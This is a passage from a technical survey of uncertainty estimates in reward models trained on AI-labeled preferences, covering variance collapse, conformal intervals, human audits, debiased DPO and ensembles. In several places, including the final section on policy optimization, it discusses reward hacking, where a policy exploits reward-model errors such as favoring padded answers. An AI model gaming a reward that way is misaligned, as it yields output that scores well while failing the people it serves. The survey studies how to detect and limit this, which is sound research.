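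Pairwise comparisons also provide little evidence about which of the two responses is the noisy one. If people compare n answers to one prompt in every combination, the data give n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. The model has 2n − 2 numbers to fit, not counting the arbitrary scale and level. Three answers give three probabilities for four unknowns, and it takes four answers for the counts to match, at six each. Most preference datasets have a single pair per prompt, so a learned σ depends largely on how the network generalizes from responses to other prompts.

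### Why consistent labels shrink the variance

The table gives the loss, −log P(winner beats loser), for a pair whose means differ by 1.

| Combined standard deviation | Loss if the model ranks the pair correctly | Loss if it ranks the pair wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 3.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.00003 | 10.4 |

Shrinking the variance always lowers the loss on correctly ranked pairs and raises it on wrongly ranked ones. When people split 70 to 30 over a kind of pair, these effects balance where the mean difference is 0.52 combined standard deviations. If a judge labels all these pairs by one consistent rule that the model can learn, the model can rank every pair correctly, and the best-fitting variance is zero. As with the Bradley-Terry margin, the optimum is infinite, but the model can approach it by shrinking the standard deviation instead of increasing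 the mean difference.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use a slightly different formula. (They are not the team of Sun, Shen and Ton, whose derivation of the Bradley-Terry model the theory section covers.) In their model, PURM, the difference z between the two draws sets the odds instead of deciding the winner outright:

P(A beats B) = average of σ(z) over z drawn from N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B²).

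Here σ(z) is the sigmoid function. PURM estimates the average by sampling. With zero variance the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so the sigmoid fixes the scale of the rewards, which the formula with Φ does not. But a single probability cannot determine both the margin and the variance. For example, a margin of 0.85 with no variance gives a probability of 70%, and so does a margin of about 1.4 with a combined standard deviation of 2.

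The variance also shrinks in PURM. The sigmoid curves downward above zero and upward below it, so spreading z lowers the sigmoid's average when the mean of z is positive and raises it when the mean is negative. Sun and colleagues present this result as desirable because the model becomes more confident about correct predictions and less confident about wrong ones. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the recorded label. With an AI judge that labels consistently, nearly all predictions can become correct in this sense, including those for pairs on which people disagree.

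Ratings on a fixed scale have a similar problem. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, whose calibration figures appear in the previous section, has a language model output a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The chance that A wins is the chance that its rating is higher:

P(A beats B) = Σ P(A gets rating i) × P(B gets a rating below i).

The normal formula applies this to continuous ratings with bell-shaped distributions. Suppose the winner's rating is 6 or 7 with equal probability, and the loser's is 5 or 6, so the winner's rating is higher 75% of the time. Moving all of the winner's probability to 7 raises this to 100% and reduces the variance of its rating from 0.25 to zero. The paper proves that moving probability upward for the winner, or downward for the loser, never lowers the objective, so training pushes all of the winner's probability toward 9 and all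 of the loser's toward 1. The paper presents this separation as an advantage because it produces clear reward differences. It also proposes the variance of the ratings as a measure of confidence, but the same push reduces that variance.

### Fitting scores instead of pairs

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained early models of this type on HelpSteer 2, a dataset that scores each response on several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. They note that such scores can come from people or AI, but don't specify which produced those in HelpSteer 2. Their 8-billion-parameter models return a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute, and the reward is a weighted sum of the attributes.

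A score R has units, so the scale is no longer arbitrary. What happens to σ then depends on the loss. One version draws a reward r from the predicted distribution and minimizes its squared distance from R. On average this equals

(μ − R)² + σ²,

so any variance is pure cost. Lou and colleagues prove that σ keeps falling under this loss, and in their runs it fell to around 0.01. The alternative is maximum likelihood, which minimizes

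log σ + (R − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term favors a small σ, and the second penalizes a σ that is small compared with the error. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error of the predicted mean, so if scores for similar responses typically differ from that mean by half a point, σ settles at 0.5. In practice, this version kept the variances at a reasonable size.

However, maximum likelihood doesn't prevent the variance from collapsing when the labeler is perfectly predictable. If the model can reproduce every score, the average error is zero, so the best σ is also zero. Scores fix the scale, but the variance still reflects only how unpredictable the labeler is.

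On RewardBench, the squared-error version ranked answers best, although its variance had collapsed. When training started from a Skywork reward model, it scored 92.9, compared with 92.0 for a version with no variance and 91.7 for maximum likelihood. When training started from a weaker reward model, the scores were 89.9, 88.3 and 87.6, respectively. A developer who chose among these versions by ranking accuracy would pick the squared-error version, even though its σ is almost useless.

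Lou and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood version to test the uncertainty estimates. Its σ was larger on multiplication problems than on conversations from the training data. They list three examples of each, and all three multiplication answers are correct, so the larger σ there reflects unfamiliar text rather than a bad response. A difference was also easier to find because the model had trained on the conversations but not on the multiplication problems.

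In their other test, on 2,000 held-out prompts, accuracy rose as they discarded responses with high uncertainty, which supports using σ to filter out doubtful comparisons. The test doesn't show whether σ is the right size, because doubling every σ and the threshold would select the same responses.

### What happens when researchers flip the labels

PURM is the only model of this kind whose developers varied the label noise directly. They trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four public preference datasets. At least part of the training data came from people, since one dataset consists of votes from the Arena platform and another is the human-preference part of the AlpacaFarm project. The paper does not describe the labelers of the other two, HelpSteer 2 and PKU-SafeRLHF.

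Since σ means little without reference to the differences between means, Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much two reward distributions overlap:

overlap = √(2σ_Aσ_B / (σ_A² + σ_B²)) × exp(−(μ_A − μ_B)² / (4(σ_A² + σ_B²))).

Identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and distributions far apart have an overlap near 0. In the example with means of 1.52 and 1, the overlap is 0.92. If both standard deviations were a tenth as large, it would be 0.001. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same constant leaves the overlap unchanged, which solves the problem of scale. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other responses.

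In the noise test of PURM, researchers reversed a share of the training labels and retrained the model. Average uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as further reversals made the labels more consistent. The rise is good evidence that PURM's uncertainty responds to label noise. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models did not follow this pattern, but this is hardly a defect, because disagreement among ensemble members is meant to capture uncertainty from limited data, not from noisy labels.

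The fall in uncertainty matters more for AI labels. A model trained mostly on reversed labels learns preferences opposite to those in the original data, yet its confidence recovers. Its uncertainty depends on whether the labels agree with each other, so consistent errors produce as little uncertainty as consistently correct labels. Switching from people who disagree with each other to an AI judge that labels consistently should therefore lower the uncertainty, regardless of the judge's accuracy.

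To test uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, Sun and colleagues compared RewardBench's chat category with five other datasets, two on mathematics, one on law, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM reported more uncertainty on all five, while the ensemble's estimates were about the same everywhere. Sun and colleagues judged the estimates only by which dataset a response came from. High average overlap can mean that the model knows little about a topic or that the answers in that dataset are about equally good. Checking PURM's errors on each dataset would distinguish the two.

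The overlap measure has other weaknesses. Training on pairs does not fix the average reward for each prompt, since the rewards of both answers can shift by the same amount, so the overlap between answers to different prompts depends partly on an arbitrary offset. A response with an unusually high mean also overlaps little with the rest and therefore counts as certain. This is dangerous in optimization, because an answer that exploits an error in the reward model gets an unusually high reward. Until the policy writes many such answers and they begin to overlap with one another, the penalty would catch them only if their σ were also large.

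RewardBench tests the probabilities more directly. PURM had an accuracy of 84.2% and a log loss of 0.468. A Bradley-Terry model trained in the same way had an accuracy of 82.9% and a log loss of 0.492, and an ensemble that averaged five such models had an accuracy of 84.8% and a log loss of 0.466. PURM thus got most of the benefit of the ensemble with about a fifth of the computation.

On difficult chat questions, though, PURM had an accuracy of 50.2% and a log loss of 1.02. A model that gave 50% to every pair would have a log loss of 0.69, so PURM was badly overconfident on these questions. The Bradley-Terry model was only slightly worse, with a log loss of 1.04. Sun and colleagues describe this comparison as a test of the rewards without the uncertainty, so they may not have used the variances in the calculation. Including them would pull the probabilities toward 50%, which would lower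 the log loss on questions where the model does no better than guessing.

### Ratings labeled by GPT-4o

The ordinal model is closer to a reward model trained on AI labels. Its 130,000 training pairs came mainly from a Skywork set and the GPT-4-annotated UltraFeedback. For additional fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored each response on aspects such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the average determined whether it was labeled bad, normal or good. People then checked answers with verifiable solutions, such as those in math and coding, and downgraded the wrong ones to bad. The fine-tuning concentrates a response's probability on the ratings for its level: 1 to 3 for bad, 4 to 6 for normal and 7 to 9 for good.

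*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* argues that such a distribution can have two peaks and so represent annotators who disagree. But the model has little opportunity to learn this from its labels. Each response in the general data has a single level, based on averaged scores from one AI model. Six human experts labeled a separate set of role-playing dialogues, but that set includes only labels that at least two of them agreed on. As with Aitchison's image datasets, selecting for agreement removes some of the variation that the model is supposed to learn.

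The reference labels for its calibration test came from GPT-4o and people, who verified them together. GPT-4o therefore helped label both the training data and the test data, so any of its preferences that passed the human check would count as correct in both.

The calibration test also measures something other than preference probabilities, probably the predicted quality level. Fine-tuning raises the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10 points in the calibration results, but lowers it from 91.3% to 88.9% in the paper's main results on the same benchmark, where the task is to pick the better of two answers. If the test does grade quality levels, the lower ECE means that the model became more reliable at telling good responses from bad ones, which is useful for rejecting poor answers, but it would not show that a predicted 70% preference matches a 70–30 split.

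The paper also does not test whether a wide distribution predicts errors. It proposes subtracting the variance or another measure of spread from the reward, but leaves this for future work.

### Quantiles and the conformal step

Scores often don't follow a symmetric distribution such as the normal. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, avoid assuming a shape by predicting quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that a response's score should fall below 90% of the time. The model learns it with the pinball loss, which is 0.9 per point when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per point when it is too high. With these weights, the loss is smallest when nine scores in ten lie below the prediction, and changing the weights gives any other quantile. The model uses the median as the reward.

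Eleven evenly spaced quantiles divide a response's possible scores into ten slices, each of which should have a 10% probability. Narrow slices mean a confident prediction. If the quantiles were right, nine neighboring slices would together contain the score 90% of the time. A model can also be overconfident about its quantiles, so Pan and colleagues add a correction from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set the width of an interval.

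They set aside 20% of the training data. For each held-out response, they find the narrowest block of neighboring slices of each size, then note the smallest number of slices whose block contains the recorded score. With 99 held-out responses and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest of these counts and use that many slices for every new response. If the quantiles were too close together, this count is higher and all the intervals widen.

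The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new response comes from the same source as the 99 others, its count is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the interval contains its score. The guarantee holds even if the reward model is inaccurate, but the intervals will then be wide.

The guarantee requires the same labeler to score the held-out and new responses. If GPT-4 scored the held-out responses, the guarantee applies to the score that GPT-4 would give a new one. Suppose an interval extends half a point to either side of the prediction and contains GPT-4's score 90% of the time. If the prediction errors are normal, their standard deviation is about 0.3 points. If people's average score differs from GPT-4's by an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same interval contains people's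 average score only about 37% of the time. If the labeler were perfectly predictable, the intervals could have almost zero width and still meet their 90% guarantee.

Coverage of 90% is also only an average, so it could be 99% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every response as the data grow, but the proof requires that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones and that each response's scores have a single peak. A response that some raters love and others hate violates the second assumption. Even the basic proof relies on each larger interval containing the smaller ones, which may not hold for the narrowest blocks when there are several peaks. Joining slices also cannot extend an interval beyond the outermost quantiles, so scores outside them remain uncovered.

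Pan and colleagues used helpfulness scores from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and severity levels from PKU-SafeRLHF. They treated all three as ground truth without discussing who assigned them. GPT-4 assigned the UltraFeedback scores, so that experiment both trained and tested the reward models on AI labels. For each method, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured the squared error of the predicted scores.

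| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best other method on each dataset | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| Quantile model with conformal step | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The quantile model did best on all three datasets, though its lead over the next method was small on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Part of the gain over the random half comes from easier data, because the scores in the chosen half vary less. On UltraFeedback, the reported errors and R² values imply that scores in the half chosen by the quantile model had a variance of about 1.9, compared with 3.4 in the random half. The methods also differ in how well they predict scores in general. The paper does not report errors on the full test sets, so the effect of better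 predictions cannot be separated from that of a better choice of responses.

These results barely test the conformal step, because that step chooses one number of slices for all responses, while the experiment depends on which responses have narrower intervals than others. The paper doesn't report how many test scores fall inside the 90% intervals, which would be the obvious check. Its abstract also claims less reward hacking (exploitation of errors in the reward model), but the experiments test only score prediction.

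Pan and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses with wide intervals during reinforcement learning. They convert an interval's width into a noise variance by dividing it by 1.645 and squaring the result. For a normal distribution, however, 1.645 standard deviations is only half the width of a 90% interval, so their formula makes the variance four times too large and discounts uncertain responses more than intended. They also acknowledge that the held-out data come from the training distribution, so the intervals may become unreliable once the policy starts to write different kinds of answers.

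A change of labeler is easier to handle than a change in the answers. If people score the held-out responses, the same calculation gives intervals that cover people's scores, even when an AI labeled all the training data. If the AI's scores predicted people's scores poorly, every interval would need more slices, including those for responses on which the AI and people agree. If more than about a tenth of people's scores fell outside the outermost quantiles, no number of slices would reach 90% coverage. The procedure would need far fewer human scores than training a reward model does. A related approach uses human data in a conformal procedure to decide how much weight to give each piece of AI feedback.

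## Corrections that use human labels or several labelers

AI labels alone can't reveal the labeler's errors. If an AI judge picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs, its labels are the same whether people would pick it 60% or 50% of the time. Researchers have tried adding outside information from a small set of human labels or from disagreement among several labelers. Liu and colleagues note that many systems trained on AI feedback still use some human supervision to maintain quality.

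### What 200 human-checked pairs can show

A developer draws 200 pairs at random from an AI-labeled dataset and asks one person about each. The person picks the judge's winner in 160 of them, so the agreement rate is 80%. Its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

This is enough to correct the average confidence. If the developer smooths the judge's hard labels to 0.8, the best margin for a pair falls from infinity to 1.39. Because the agreement rate is uncertain, that margin could be between about 1.1 and 1.8, but this error is small compared with the one it replaces.

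The audit gives much less precise estimates for particular kinds of prompt. Suppose the dataset has ten equally common kinds, such as coding or medical questions. Each then has about 20 audited pairs, and the standard error for one kind is 8.9 points. If the judge agrees with people on 60% of coding pairs and 82% of all the others, the overall rate is still about 80%, and a reward model smoothed to 0.8 is 20 points overconfident on coding. The audit could miss this, because there is about a one in eight chance that 15 or more of the 20 coding pairs will match. It could also raise a false alarm, because there is about a one in seven chance that at least one of the nine other kinds will have 12 or fewer matches. Getting a standard error of 2.8 points for every kind would take 2,000 pairs.

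A bias that affects all kinds of prompts is easier to find. Suppose the judge chose the longer answer in 120 of the 200 pairs and the shorter answer in the other 80. People agreed with 90 of the longer choices (75%) and 70 of the shorter ones (87.5%). The difference of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of 5.4, so it is probably real, provided the developer decided to check length before looking at the data.

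With only one human vote per pair, researchers also can't tell the judge's errors from disagreement among people, and only errors call for changing any winners. A single vote would match the judge 80% of the time if the judge always sides with an 80% majority, but also if people are unanimous and the judge is wrong on a fifth of the pairs. A second human vote on each pair would help distinguish these cases, because two people would agree with each other 68% of the time in the first and always in the second.

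### Recalibrating a panel of judges

Li used human-checked pairs and other pairs with known answers to recalibrate whole panels of judges, and examined whether a developer should keep all the judges or only the most accurate ones. The study covers four benchmarks. In each of 100 random splits, Li fitted the correction on half the pairs and tested it on the other half.

The method first gives each judge a weight based on its record on the calibration pairs,

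log((right verdicts + 1) / (wrong verdicts + 1)),

and adds up the weights for each answer. A judge that is right on 70 of 100 pairs has a weight of 0.83. One that is right on only 30 has a weight of −0.83, so its vote counts equally strongly for the answer it rejected. A judge with a short record gets less weight. Three right verdicts out of four give 0.69, while 75 out of 100 give 1.07.

Adding weights this way assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If ten judges are each right 70% of the time and all pick A, the sum implies a probability of 99.98%. If correlated errors leave them with only as much information as 3.5 independent judges, the probability should be about 95%. Li therefore fits two further corrections on the calibration pairs. Platt scaling can shrink the sum, and beta calibration, which has three constants, can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts.

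The table gives the log loss on the test pairs after all the corrections.

| Benchmark | Judges | Calibration pairs | Log loss, best five judges | Log loss, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 175 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 104 | about 1,490 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | about 930 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 53 | about 210 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Keeping all the judges gave the lower loss on every benchmark. Without the corrections, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy and sometimes log loss, so the advantage of a large panel depends on having labeled pairs. Li explains that weak judges' disagreement helps identify difficult pairs, and that a judge with a stable bias is useful once the method has learned to reverse that bias.

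The losses are surprisingly low. A loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench means that the method typically gives the correct answer a probability of 98%, whereas GPT-5.4's κ of 0.61 on that benchmark corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 80%. It would be worth checking whether the data nearly always list the winner first. If so, a correction with a free constant could learn that and reach a loss near zero with any panel. Even if the losses are right, data that mark a single winner for each comparison can't test whether the method is calibrated to divided human preferences.

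### Reading preferences from a judge's activations

Researchers can also use human labels to train a probe on a judge's internal activations, as Radharapu and colleagues did to estimate confidence. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes to predict which answer people preferred, regardless of the judge's verdict. They wanted to know whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict lacks the relevant information or fails to use it.

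They tested 50 open models on the adversarial part of LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. Averaged over both answer orders, the models' verdicts matched the human label 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Probes on the same models' activations matched it 84.6% of the time.

Much of that gain could come from length. On these pairs, always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, and a probe can learn this rule from the human labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. Its accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So the activations contain information about preferences that is missing from the verdict, but less than the first figure suggests.

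The table shows average results for seven of the eight benchmarks. The length score measures how well length alone predicts the human label, and a score near 0.5 is about as good as guessing.

| Benchmark | Length score | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Arena | 0.59 | 61.6% | 63.1% |
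| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The gain is large where length predicts the label and small elsewhere. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore recommend computing the length score first and training a probe only if that score is high. On ordinary preference data the probe did poorly, gaining 1.5 points on Arena votes and losing 2.7 on HH-RLHF.

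This may be partly because people's disagreement leaves little room for improvement. On MT-Bench, two people agree 64.6% of the time. If each label is one person's vote, no predictor can match more than about 77% of the labels on average, and the probe already matches 75.6%.

The probes and the alternatives, including fine-tuning the judge, all had the same number of human labels available. Mukherjee and Sitaram also report that the probes' labels work better than the judge's verdicts for preference training, and that a probe can flag pairs on which the judge is probably wrong. Their accuracy figures don't show whether the probes' probabilities are calibrated, so a developer who wanted soft labels from a probe would still have to check them against more human votes.

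### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

The methods so far use human labels to improve the AI labels before training. Prediction-powered inference instead combines both kinds of label in one estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as combining a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one to make the estimate more precise.

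The audit of 200 pairs can illustrate this. The judge chose the longer answer in 60% of those pairs, and people did so in 50% of them (90 + 10 of the 200). Suppose the judge chose the longer answer in 61% of the full dataset of 60,000 pairs. The estimate of how often people would choose it is

people's rate in the audit + λ × (judge's rate in the full dataset − judge's rate in the audit).

With λ = 1, this gives 50 + (61 − 60) = 51%. The term in brackets corrects for chance in which pairs were audited. Its expected value is zero however biased the judge is, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

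The standard error is 3.5 points with the 200 human votes alone. Adding the 60,000 AI labels reduces it to 3.1 points with λ = 1 and 2.8 with the best value, λ = 0.625. At the best value, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 320 human votes alone. This gain is modest, and more AI labels would not increase it, because the remaining error comes from pairs on which the person and the judge disagree.

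Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to preference training. Their debiased version of DPO minimizes

AI loss on the full dataset + (human loss − AI loss) on the audited pairs.

Suppose the judge always picks A on a kind of pair where people split 70 to 30. The first term alone pushes the margin toward infinity. The correction changes the average label from 1 to 1 + (0.7 − 1) = 0.7, and the best margin becomes 0.85, which matches the human split. Unlike temperature scaling, the method can also reverse the judge's preference if people mostly choose B.

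The correction works on averages over similar pairs and can misbehave on single ones. Take an audited pair where the judge chose A and the person chose B. The human loss minus the AI loss is

−log σ(−m) + log σ(m) = m,

which has no minimum. A network flexible enough to fit that pair by itself can keep lowering the total loss by making the margin more negative. Xia and colleagues' theory rules this out by assuming that rewards are bounded. In practice, early stopping or a penalty on large margins would have to do so.

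Their guarantee concerns how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, measured by average reward under people's preferences. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights),

where N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, v a measure of how flexible the policy is, and ν the rate at which the judge and people disagree. A judge that agrees with people more often therefore reduces the number of human labels needed. The guarantee assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent them. It also limits v, which for a large neural network may be too big for the bound to have any practical value.

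The weights in the last term are needed when the human-labeled answers come from a different chatbot. An answer that the new chatbot is three times as likely to write as the old one gets a factor of 3, and the weight of a pair is the product of its two answers' factors. The theory assumes that these ratios stay within limits, which is a strong assumption for long texts. If each token is 5% more likely under the new chatbot, a 100-token answer is about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 17,000.

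Xia and colleagues also propose a method that drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference policy's. Errors in the weights and in the judge's probabilities affect its guarantee only through their product, so the method tolerates moderate errors in both.

To test debiased DPO, they trained a small language model to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. GPT-4o-mini supplied the stand-in human labels. They flipped 40% of these at random to create the "AI labels", then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. Judged by a sentiment classifier, ordinary DPO on the mixture beat the starting model 83.9% of the time, debiased DPO 93.3%, and DPO on true labels only 96.1%.

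The experiment shows that the correction recovers from labels made very noisy by random flips, but it doesn't test a judge that consistently prefers the wrong kind of answer, which is the problem the method is meant to solve. Also, few developers could afford human labels on a fifth of their data. *DeDPO* (2026) provides some evidence on actual AI annotators. It applies a similar correction to image generators and reports results that match or exceed training on human labels alone.

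Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, object that insisting on an unbiased estimate can be too costly when human labels are scarce. They prove that its variance has a floor set by the number of human labels, except in a special case. Their alternative gives a weight a to the unbiased correction and 1 − a to the AI labels alone. With unlimited AI labels, the best weight is

a = B² / (B² + V),

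where B is the AI labels' bias and V the variance of the unbiased estimate. Their method applies this to each step of training, but the same algebra works for the audit. There V is 2.8² = 7.8 in squared percentage points. With a bias of 10 points, a is 0.93, and the typical error falls only from 2.8 to 2.7 points. If the bias were 2 points and V stayed the same, a would be 0.34 and the typical error 1.6 points.

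The developer doesn't know B, and the estimate from the 200 audited pairs has a standard error of 3.1 points, too large to tell a bias of 2 points from one of 6. Frankel and colleagues adjust the weight during training, using statistics from each batch of examples. They report better results than earlier methods in tests that include DPO on UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. If the trusted labels in that test were UltraFeedback's own, they came from GPT-4, so the result would show that the method can combine two labelers but not that it recovers human preferences. With a = 0.34, two thirds of the labeler's bias stays in the result, so an interval based on the variance alone will be too narrow.

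All of these combinations depend on how the developer chose the pairs to audit. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* says that most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume a fixed sampling scheme, and it extends the approach to pairs of models chosen based on earlier votes. A developer who sends people only the pairs on which the judge was uncertain will find low agreement and, without reweighting, will overcorrect the labels on easy pairs.

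### Vote shares from several labelers

Measuring disagreement among AI judges is cheaper than collecting human votes, but it reflects only the errors the judges don't share. If two judges' errors in the margin each have standard deviation b and their correlation is ρ, the estimate of b from their disagreement is b√(1 − ρ). With b = 0.5, the estimate is 0.45 when ρ = 0.2 but only 0.22 when ρ = 0.8. Since AI judges' errors tend to be positively correlated, their disagreement is better treated as a lower limit on labeler error.

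The usual way to combine several labelers is to use their vote share as a soft label. If seven out of ten prefer A, the label is 0.7. The labelers can be people, different AI models, or one model with different instructions. For example, asking a judge about the same pair under each of Constitutional AI's 16 principles would produce a vote share. A vote share from AI judges, like any other soft label from AI, still needs checking against human votes.

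Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train an ensemble whose members stand for different points of view. Each member votes for the answer to which it gives the higher reward. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of members that prefer A equals the share of people who do. Its error is the average of

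(share of members − share of people)².

The members of this ensemble are meant to disagree wherever people do, so a 70–30 split among them represents aleatoric uncertainty rather than the epistemic uncertainty that ensemble disagreement usually represents.

An ensemble can represent some preferences that a single reward function cannot. For example, suppose three equally large groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single set of scores can place A above B, B above C and C above A, but an ensemble with one member per group matches all three shares exactly.

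Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble is enough. The number of members needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of population size. This is because k members that each copy the preferences of one randomly drawn person give an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 members, the typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points. They also prove that removing members with extreme views worsens calibration by only a limited amount. However, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard (NP-hard), even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

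In practice, they build the ensemble one member at a time, training each new reward model on the remaining calibration error. These ensembles had a lower squared error than the best possible single reward function. The comparison favors the ensemble because the single function is also scored by its vote share, and it has only one vote per pair. On a pair with a 70–30 preference split, its share is 0 or 1, so its squared error is at least 0.09. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a margin of about 0.85 would have no error on that pair if its predicted probability were used instead of its vote.

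Training requires several votes per pair, and a vote share based on only a few votes is a rough estimate. If people split 70–30 on a pair, the share observed from five votes has a standard deviation of about 20 points. This noise raises every ensemble's measured error by the same expected amount, so it doesn't favor one ensemble over another, but the measured error can't be treated as the distance from people's true preferences.

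Vote shares also don't determine whether the same people hold two views. If people split evenly over one pair about politics and another about writing style, the shares are the same whether both pairs divide people into the same two halves or the two opinions are unrelated. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim to match the shares, not to recover the groups behind them.

### Weighting pairs by the reliability of the answers

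In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the AI's preference labels unchanged but weight each pair by how reliable its two answers are. They argue that a comparison is only as trustworthy as the answers in it.

One method uses conformal prediction to measure an answer's reliability. It scores how unusual each answer is, using the answer's probability under the language model or, if that is unavailable, how often similar answers appear when the model responds to the same prompt repeatedly. A calibration set with known answers then determines the cutoffs for two sets of answers, one with 80% coverage and one with 50%. Each set has a weight, and a pair gets that weight if both answers belong to the same set, or the average of the two weights if they belong to different sets. The pair's loss is multiplied by its weight in DPO or reward-model training.

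Chen and colleagues tested this with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. GPT-4o graded the answers on four criteria, each out of 100. The weights raised the average grade above that of ordinary training in all 18 comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The method performed about as well as others that weight pairs by uncertainty about the preference itself.

The conformal guarantee is weaker than the weights imply. A set contains a correct answer with at least the stated probability, but an individual answer in the set may be less likely than that to be correct. Chen and colleagues also treat the set with higher coverage as more reliable, which is debatable because a looser cutoff lets in more unusual answers.

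The weights also don't correct the labels. The best margin for a hard label is infinite, even if its weight is halved. When similar pairs have opposite labels, weights can affect the final margins by changing which labels count for more. If a judge always prefers the longer of two reliable answers, all those pairs keep a high weight and the reward model fully learns the preference for length.

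## Policy optimization: whether uncertainty estimates prevent overoptimization

Label corrections and pair weights take effect while the reward model is training. An uncertainty estimate can also help later, as a penalty on the reward during policy optimization. It is hard to test whether the penalty itself helps, because most methods that estimate uncertainty also improve the rewards. For example, a policy trained on an ensemble may do better only because the ensemble ranks answers more accurately.

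### Mean, minimum and penalized mean

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the rewards R₁ to R_k from an ensemble into a single reward:

- the mean, (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
- the minimum, which is the lowest reward that any member gives
- the penalized mean, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' rewards

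Suppose five ensemble members give an answer rewards of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.5. The mean is 1.70 and the minimum is 0.5. The variance is 0.364, so with λ = 0.5 the penalized mean is 1.70 − 0.18 = 1.52. If every member gives a second answer a reward of 1.6, the first answer ranks higher by the mean, but the second ranks higher by the minimum and the penalized mean.

If the reward is the mean of the ensemble's scores, one member that badly overrates an answer can be enough to make the policy favor it. Using the minimum prevents this unless every member overrates the answer, but a single member that underrates a good answer can then keep the policy from learning it.

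Suppose the fifth member was right, and people would rate this padded answer at 0.5. If the training labels came from an AI labeler that favors long answers, all five members can learn that preference. Their rewards might then be 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. The mean is 2.0, the minimum is 1.9, and the variance is only 0.004, so the penalty is 0.002. All three rules score the answer at least 1.4 points too high. The shared error cancels out of the variance, as it does when one judge labels a pair repeatedly, so no value of λ can make the penalty reflect it.

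### Simulated labels with and without noise

Coste and colleagues followed the setup of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. Each ensemble had five small proxies that were trained on the same 46,000 pairs and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers used two versions of the data, one in which all the labels matched the gold model and one in which they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

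With best-of-n sampling and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. Selecting by the ensemble mean led to overoptimization only with noisy labels. The other two rules did not lead to overoptimization in either case, even at n = 12,500.

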